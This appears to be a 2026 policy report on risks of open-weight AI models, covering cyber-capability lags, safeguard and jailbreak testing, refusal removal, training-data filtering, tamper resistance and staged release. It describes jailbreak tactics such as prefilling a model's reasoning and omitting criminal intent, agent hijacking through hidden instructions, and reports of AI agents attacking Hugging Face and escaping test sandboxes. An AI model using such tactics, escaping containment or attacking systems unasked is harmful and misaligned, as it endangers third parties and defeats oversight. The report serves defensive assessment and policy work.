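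The warning is long enough if defenders can prepare within the lag. If they need longer, they are exposed for the difference. A browser company that can send out a fix in one month would be safe with either a ten-month or a five-month lag. A hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment would be exposed for two months with a ten-month lag and seven months with a five-month lag.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had measured. In its July comparison, UK AISI warned that the lag figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

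Early testing found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, used ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The worst outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat.

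On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers then tested the model and concluded that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In 410 runs on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete attacks and Mythos built 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

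Those figures are 12.2% and 13.7%, and chance alone could easily produce such a small difference in 410 runs. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in the comparison. But Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's 17 September assessment, which also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

For this one skill, the warning period lasted a little over four months, from April until the end of August. During that time, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a fix and every user has to install it.

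Tests of closed models also can't show which open-weight model will catch up, or when. In July, Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench by 32% to 24%, counting partial progress. By September, Z.ai had the stronger model. In a separate Anthropic test, models tried to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash never succeeded. A regulator who relied on an average lag would have known roughly when to worry, but would have had to test GLM-5.3 to learn that it had the capability.

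### Safeguards on hosted and downloaded models

Safeguard results depend on how the testers accessed the model. A test of the developer's own service covers the model and any filters around it, so it shows what an ordinary customer could get. A test of downloaded weights leaves out those filters and is closer to what someone gets by running the model privately. Even this test is lenient, because testers usually leave the model's trained refusals in place and an attacker can remove them.

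| Tester | Model | How the testers ran it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers, refusals left in place |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Without using the developers' own services |
| Irregular | GLM-5.2 | Self-hosted |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Hosted version, before Moonshot published the weights |

In the first of three safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI sent the model 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and it refused most of them. In the second, CAISI tried 30 public "jailbreaks" (ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals) and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

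Next, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack but don't mention a victim or a criminal purpose. The model never refused, even though each task could run to 300 messages. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But the result does rule out the possibility that GLM-5.2 usually refuses this kind of work.

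The last test used sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were. A detailed answer can be wrong, so this test doesn't show how much the model would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Dual-use tasks are relevant to both legitimate researchers and attackers. Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

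Differences in wording probably explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests that state a criminal purpose but to treat the same work as ordinary engineering when no bad purpose is stated. An attacker who knows this can leave out the purpose.

Other Chinese models have done worse. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it had also run on its own servers. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent any attack attempts in the joint British and American test, although the testers used a hosted version that could have had filters. UK AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a short cyber task but complied when asked again a few times.

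Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A deceptive prompt that cast the model as an autonomous attacker worked 64% of the time. Another technique, writing the beginning of the model's private reasoning, worked 92% of the time. The second technique requires unusual control over the model, which anyone who runs the weights has.

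Some results are more favorable to open-weight models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI assistant will read while doing something else. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. Resistance to hijacking matters to a company that uses the model as an assistant, because the victim of a hijacking is the user.

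### Closed models with weak safeguards

Some closed models have weak safeguards too. Stanford University's HELM Safety tests score models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results as of November 2025. On HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests, xAI's closed Grok-4 scored 0.40 and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored 0.47. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both closed, scored 0.92 and 0.98. In these results, the developer made more difference to the score than whether the weights were public.

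In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimated how much money an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for four closed models. A universal jailbreak works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. To make the estimate, FAR.AI built a tool that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts.

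Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort to learn from failed attempts, so a skilled attacker could probably spend less.

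Google is one of the three companies in all the federal programmes, yet FAR.AI broke its model's safeguards for the price of a cheap phone. FAR.AI published its results before the framework and the Accord existed, so these programmes may still improve safeguards. For now, a developer's participation in a programme is poor evidence that its safeguards work.

Jailbreaking a closed model is still riskier for the attacker than running a downloaded one, because the company may notice the attempt and ban the account.

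### The incidents of 2026

The best-known AI security incidents of 2026 involved closed models from large developers. They include the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the escape of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 during a test. The closest case among open-weight models is Kimi K3's escape, which caused no direct harm, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026).

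These incidents are good evidence that large, well-known developers are not necessarily safe. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test meant to measure dangerous skills. Safeguards that refuse customers' harmful requests did not prevent the attack because no customer had requested it.

Known incidents are weak evidence that open-weight models are safer than closed ones. The most capable models were closed, so one would expect them to cause the most dramatic accidents. Large developers also monitor their systems, and some publish what goes wrong. If a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on rented computers and uses it to break into a company, investigators may find the break-in without ever learning which model helped. Lists of incidents therefore tend to leave out misuse of open-weight models.

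The Hugging Face break-in also produced the best example of open weights helping a defender. After closed models refused, the company used GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face needed a model that would answer technical questions about attacks without refusing, the same behaviour that looks like a failure in SaferAI's test. A model often can't tell an investigator from an intruder, because both may send it the same malicious code.

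In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed an open letter arguing that open weights aid defence and outside scrutiny. The tests above support the point about scrutiny. Access to the weights of GLM-5.2 allowed CAISI to reproduce some of the scores Z.ai had published. The testers could run only some of their cyber evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model before it published the weights.

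### Marginal risk

Both sides in this debate often compare a model with the wrong thing. Critics compare an open-weight model with a world in which nobody could get such help, and defenders compare it with the most dangerous closed model. What matters for a decision about release is marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes the term from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and defines it as the amount by which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. In symbols:

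marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

The second term includes everything an attacker could use instead, such as search engines, textbooks, hired experts, older open-weight models and closed models with weak safeguards.

By this standard, GLM-5.2's failure to refuse SaferAI's tasks is weak evidence of how much risk it adds. If attackers could already get the same help from an older model they can download, GLM-5.2 would add little risk however readily it complied. If it were the first freely available model able to give that help, it would add substantial risk even if it refused reliably, because people can remove the safeguards that make it refuse. For a model with public weights, a refusal test mainly shows how easily a casual user could misuse it, while a capability test is more informative about determined attackers.

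The case that GLM-5.3 added risk is stronger. It passed Anthropic's test of taking over a running program, which Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had failed. Mythos Preview could do it too, but Anthropic had released that model only to selected users, so attackers could hardly have used it. Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, which limits who would benefit. That would reduce the added risk from lone attackers more than from organised groups. The objection is weaker for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which built an attack from several known flaws for $20.40.

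Some developers now measure marginal risk before they release weights. In OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, but may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models. The comparison with open-weight models is more useful here, because o3 had safeguards and OpenAI monitored its users.

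The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the developer of the open-weight model Beam, similarly argues that Beam has about as much knowledge of chemistry as other open-weight models and does not add to the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. The developer relied partly on an outside evaluation, which makes the claim more credible than if it had used only its own tests.

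If every developer argues this way, though, the baseline rises with each release. If ten models in a row each added 5% to the capability that anyone can download, each developer could fairly call its contribution small, but together they would raise the total by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tests may not detect steps of that size. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, and a difference like that could easily hide a real improvement of two or three points. Measuring each new model against what was available on a fixed date would show the gradual rise.

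The same reasoning applies to benefits. Hugging Face gained from GLM-5.2 only to the extent that its alternatives were worse. If Z.ai had never published the model, the investigators might have used an older open-weight model or asked a closed developer for special access, and they might have lost time during the attack. The case shows that open weights can help a defender when closed services refuse, but one case can't establish whether such benefits outweigh the help that open weights give attackers.

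### What nobody has measured

No study has compared the harm caused by groups of covered and uncovered models with similar capabilities. Testers have chosen uncovered models because they are unusually capable, so the results can't be averaged into a figure for uncovered models in general. The tests also provide little evidence about closed models from small companies, which outsiders can't download and governments have rarely had a reason to test.

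The published lag figures are mostly about cyber skills. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not establish whether the answers were right, and none of these tests measured whether people did better in a laboratory when using an open-weight model. There is also little independent work on safeguards. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which a cloud company commissioned, notes that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models barely exist. It found Claude Opus 4.8 safer than all three, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, partly because the open-weight models exposed their written reasoning, which could contain material that the final answer left out.

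Small developers' systems are the largest gap in coverage, but one reason for optimism is that many of them use small models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and found that removing safeguards increased dangerous capabilities much more in the larger models. A ten-person firm that builds its assistant on a tiny model probably can't do much harm with it. But the same firm could build on GLM-5.3, which can attack a browser. Its product would then have that model's abilities, with only the safeguards that survived the firm's own training.

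Testing a random sample would show how common such cases are. If researchers tested 300 randomly chosen derived models and found no dangerous ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all derived models were dangerous. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August, so even with that result, about 1,500 models in that family could still be dangerous.

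## Assessing an open-weight model before release

Outsiders ran most of the tests described above after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer stop anyone from getting the model. An assessment before release can still change the decision to release, but a developer that tests an open-weight model as if it were closed can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Why a closed model's assessment does not transfer

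The developer of a closed model can test it together with safeguards such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Suppose the model's trained refusals stop 90% of dangerous requests, and a filter stops 90% of the rest. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 10 (1%) get an answer, and the company may ban the senders before they try again. That 1% rate applies only to the developer's service. Someone who downloads the same model can run it without the filter, so 100 requests get an answer. If they also remove the refusals, all 1,000 do.

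*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that publishing filters alongside the weights can be very valuable, although anyone who has the model can easily switch them off.

Refusals are fragile because of how developers add them. A model learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers train it to refuse later, in a much shorter stage. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, this later training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. A little more training can undo that suppression.

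People now remove refusals from open-weight models on a large scale. In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of models from Meta, Google and others. The altered models answered requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. Altering one of Meta's models took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

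The download figure comes from someone with a stake in it. Even so, a developer should assume that a version of its model without refusals will appear almost immediately. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its open models can do and doesn't publish any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

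### Six steps

A suitable assessment describes the model as a determined user could have it. That takes six steps:

1. **Measure dangerous capability without safeguards.** Testers use a version that doesn't refuse, so a low score means the model can't do the task.
2. **Estimate what further training could add.** Testers choose a realistic attacker and budget, then train the model to be as dangerous as that budget allows.
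3. **Attach tools.** A model that can search the web, run programs or work through a long plan may do things that it can't do in a plain conversation.
4. **Compare it with models people can already download.** The comparison is fair only if the testers put the same effort into getting good results from the other models.
5. **Decide on release.** The developer compares the results with a limit that it set before testing. It can publish the weights, offer only a hosted service, retrain the model or abandon it.
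6. **Record what nobody tested.** Otherwise, readers may take silence about a risk as a finding that the risk is low.

Testers also have to allow for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost always fail a single test, but someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. People who run the model on their own computers can make as many attempts as their time and computing budget allow, and no provider can cut off their access.

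### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed most of these steps before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, OpenAI defines High capability as giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

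In their tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could retrain the model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. The assumption makes sense even though few novices have such resources, because one skilled group could retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else.

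The team first trained the model to answer unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist questions and laboratory problems, with web browsing | 264 security puzzles, with a terminal and web browsing |
| Effect | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
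| Compared with OpenAI's closed o3 | One point higher on one internal test, lower on the others; similar on average in outside tests | Equal or lower on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

In one test, the released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, so an assessor who saw only the first score might have thought that the model lacked the knowledge. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the team had created training data for that skill.

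Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

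OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Wallace and colleagues list most of the study's limits themselves. Their training data were fairly small and their tools simple. They didn't retrain the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, though an attacker might. They also compared their retrained model with rival models that nobody had retrained. Retraining could have made the rivals stronger too, so gpt-oss probably added less to the available risk than the comparison suggests.

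Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a comparison with existing models is "based on a moving target" and that OpenAI decided without external oversight. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run some of the tests but did not make the decision. Wallace and colleagues partly accept the first objection, which is the rising-baseline problem described earlier, and recommend also considering absolute risk.

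The finding on cybersecurity also applies only to that model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test published in October 2026 in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten developers. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version of its model. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in no more than a sentence. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Developers may have done some of this work without reporting it, but outsiders can't count unreported work as assurance.

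A larger review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), found much the same. It argues that most evaluation practices were made for closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights, and it proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4). Of 37 open-weight model families released from 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none. Casper co-wrote both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

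Competition may be part of the reason. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

### Filtering the training data

Since users can remove a model's refusals once its weights are released, a developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material, usually by removing it from the pretraining data.

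O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Software checked every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. In a milder version, a small model rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

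The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 weight updates, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred.

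This is a strong result, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two advanced chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training data, so it cost a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. A richer attacker could train for much longer but might struggle to find enough suitable text. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

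Newer methods may make unwanted knowledge even harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with repeated training steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this treatment as to undo filtering alone. Stronger suppression also did some damage to the model's other knowledge, although this trade-off improved in larger models. The factor of 20 may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

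Filtering has several known weaknesses:

- **The model can read what it never learned.** O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The team notes that a user who can search for the information may not need the model, so it might add little.
- **A partial filter may do nothing measurable.** OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar closed model. Halving the data is much weaker than removing it, so this doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result.
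- **Filters make mistakes.** They can miss material, especially across many languages, and remove harmless science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. A developer therefore has to test the finished model as well as the filter.
- **Users can put the data back.** *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which further training on the virus genomes that Evo 2's developers had left out improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. How the model would have performed without filtering is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much protection remained.

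Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice when someone is using it for a malicious purpose. This matters more for a hosted service, which relies on the model to recognise bad requests, than for a downloaded copy, whose owner can remove the refusals anyway.

### Training a model to resist tampering

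A developer can also change a model after pretraining so that its safeguards are harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects while trying to preserve everything else. Related "unlearning" methods try to remove the model's knowledge of a subject.

These methods have a poor record against determined testers. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report their own defences withstanding thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, even the best seem to last only several hundred steps. Stronger defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences added after pretraining were largely unsuccessful.

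Further training can also undo circuit breaking by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might train a model on its own documents, and the protection quickly wore off. Models with filtered training data still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after the same training.

Circuit breaking did make models less able to use a dangerous passage that the testers supplied, so combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. But every defence failed when the testers both retrained a model and supplied the relevant text.

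O'Brien and colleagues supplemented the training data with documents containing deliberately false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Even a defence that lasts for thousands of steps may delay an attacker only briefly. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps a defence survives is useful for comparing methods, but an assessor also needs to know how much money, data and skill those steps require.

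### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, many of which appear in scientific papers that a filter can recognise. A model without most of these facts can still write, translate and program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

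Hacking draws much more on skills that the developer wants the model to have. A model that can find bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit, and both require the same understanding of programming and networks. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in this field. Removing every text that would help an attacker would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

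The gpt-oss model usually failed at hacking because it managed its time badly or gave up, not because it lacked specialised information. Developers are working hard to correct those general weaknesses, and each improvement will make a model better at hacking even if its training data contain no hacking manuals. GLM-5.3 worked from the Firefox fixes, which gave it much of the specialised information it needed.

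For biology, a developer can reasonably offer filtering as part of the evidence that a model is safe to publish, if it also tests the resulting model. For cybersecurity, the decision to publish has to depend mainly on what the model can do and how quickly defenders can prepare.

### Does the assessment cover derived models?

Changing a model is much cheaper than building one. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, lists fine-tuning, compression and merging models among the usual methods. Nobody could assess every derived model separately, so it matters whether the assessment of the original model also covers the models derived from it.

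It can cover them for dangerous capability, if the original assessment included a worst case. Let *K*(*M*, *b*) be the greatest dangerous capability that anyone could get from model *M* with a budget of *b*. Suppose an assessment establishes that *K*(*M*, *B*) stays within a limit *L*. Someone then spends *c* on turning *M* into a derived model *M*′. It follows that:

*K*(*M*′, *B* − *c*) ≤ *K*(*M*, *B*) ≤ *L*

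Anyone who could reach a dangerous capability through the derived model could also have reached it from the original by paying for the same changes. If the testers assumed an attacker might spend $1 million modifying the original, and a small firm spends $2,000 fine-tuning it, the assessment still covers an attacker who spends up to another $998,000 on the firm's model.

The argument holds only if the budget includes everything that went into the derived model, including data and help from other models. Costs add up over generations, so 20 successive changes at $100,000 each would exceed the $1 million budget. Testers never know *K* exactly, because someone may later find a better way to train the model. An assessment should therefore leave a margin below the limit, and developers should repeat it when training methods improve substantially.

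Safeguards don't carry over in the same way, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A refusal rate measured on the original model therefore gives little assurance about a customer-service assistant a firm builds from it. Filtering the training data is the main exception, since the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment still lacked the excluded knowledge after harmless fine-tuning.

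The table applies this reasoning to common changes. It assumes that the original assessment included a worst case.

| Change | Does the capability finding still apply? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Yes | Nothing in the model |
| Compression | Usually, as an upper limit | Refusals and reliability |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary business data | Yes, within the tested budget | Refusals and reliability |
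| Fine-tuning on biology or security data | Only if the testers tried similar data and at least as much training | Capability in that field, and refusals |
| Merging with another model | Only if the testers allowed for the other model's abilities | Capability and refusals |
| Distillation from a stronger model | No | Capability and refusals |
| Adding more powerful tools | Only if the testers used comparable tools | Capability with the new tools |
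| Deliberate removal of refusals | Yes, as an upper limit | Reliability; assume there are no refusals |

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that models whose refusals have been removed can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently. Even for ordinary use, a company can't assume that such a model is as accurate as the original was in published tests.

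The table suggests better triggers for a new assessment than computing power alone, which is all the EU's one-third figure measures. A small amount of training on dangerous data can matter more than a large amount on customer records. Suitable triggers would be new data in a dangerous field, a second parent model, a stronger teacher model, more powerful tools, or total spending above the budget the original testers assumed. A firm that meets none of these triggers could run only a short check of refusals and reliability.

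If the original developer tested only refusals, though, the firm can reuse almost none of its assessment. Most firms that build on open weights are in this position, judging by how few developers report testing altered versions.

The firm must also show that its model comes from the assessed original. Casper and colleagues note that checking whether two particular models are related takes little computation, but tracing every model on a hub would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work poorly on merged models, and fine-tuning or compression can erase the hidden marks that some developers add to identify their models. Confirming a model's origin is much easier if the firm honestly names the parent model.

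### Staged and tiered release

A developer can release a model in stages, for example by starting with invited testers, then offering a hosted service, and publishing the weights only later. Z.ai did a brief version of this when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Casper and colleagues favour stages because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. One stage could be a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, where the developer can see what they try to turn it into.

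Anyone planning serious misuse has good reason to wait until they can download the model, so a few weeks of hosting it without incident are weak evidence of safety. Hosting is better for finding faults that affect ordinary users, who have no reason to hide their activity.

A developer can also release only part of a model, keeping some layers on a server while users run the rest. This slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could instead encrypt the model so that people can use it only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the larger gpt-oss model has.

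A tiered release sets conditions according to the model's risk. In Özcan and colleagues' proposal, developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks, and more advanced models would face stricter conditions. Some future weights might be released only to verified users for approved purposes. Anyone could download a small translation model, while a model that can build complete cyberattacks might go to selected security teams.

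Restricted access is hard to maintain, because a single leaked copy has the same effect as a public release. If 100 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Limiting access to verified users is therefore better thought of as a way to delay wider access, which may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

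Some also object to the proposal on principle. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them concentrates power and creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can find and correct faults. NVIDIA gains from the spread of these models because it sells the chips that run them, but the point about scrutiny is sound. It is strongest against permanent restrictions on a wide range of models. Testing the most capable ones for a few weeks would delay public scrutiny but not prevent it.

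In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out doing so later. It warned that restrictions would substantially burden the people who build and use open models, and that early restrictions would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge the risks. The evidence of added risk is stronger for cybersecurity now that an open-weight model can build complete attacks, but still limited for biology.

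The hardest objection to answer about restricting releases is that other countries may not follow. NTIA notes that the effect of any restriction depends largely on international agreement. If an American developer holds back a model and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one, attackers can use the Chinese model and the American developer loses customers. Restrictions work best before anyone has published a model with the capability in question. NTIA calls the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2's cyber skills, which leaves governments little time to agree on a limit and persuade developers in other countries to observe it.

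## Assurance after release by hubs, hosts and public testers

Assessment before release requires a developer who is willing to carry it out and to keep the weights private if the results are bad. Some developers are unwilling, some work in countries where no law requires it, and the maker of a derived model may be identifiable only by a username. Once such a model is public, testers can still download and test it, hubs can decide whether to keep offering it, hosts can watch for misuse, and buyers can reject products that come without evidence of safety.

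### Public testers

A government institute can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as CAISI's tests of Chinese models showed. It can also retrain the model or remove its refusals, which few developers of closed models would allow. But testers can learn little from the weights about the developer's own tests or how people use the model. And testers who want more access to a small developer's closed model than a customer has still need the developer's agreement.

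New York is about to become a third public tester alongside CAISI and UK AISI. According to The Paypers (2026), the state's governor has launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office that enforces the RAISE Act review the safety frameworks companies submit. Only large frontier developers have to submit a framework, but The Paypers mentions no such limit on the centre's own evaluations, so the centre could presumably test an open-weight model from a start-up that doesn't have to submit one.

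Publishing a bad test result can warn users and give hubs and hosts a reason to act, but it can also show attackers which model to download. A tester with a serious finding might therefore tell the hubs, the hosts and the makers of vulnerable software first and publish the details later, as security researchers already do with software flaws.

### Choosing which models to test

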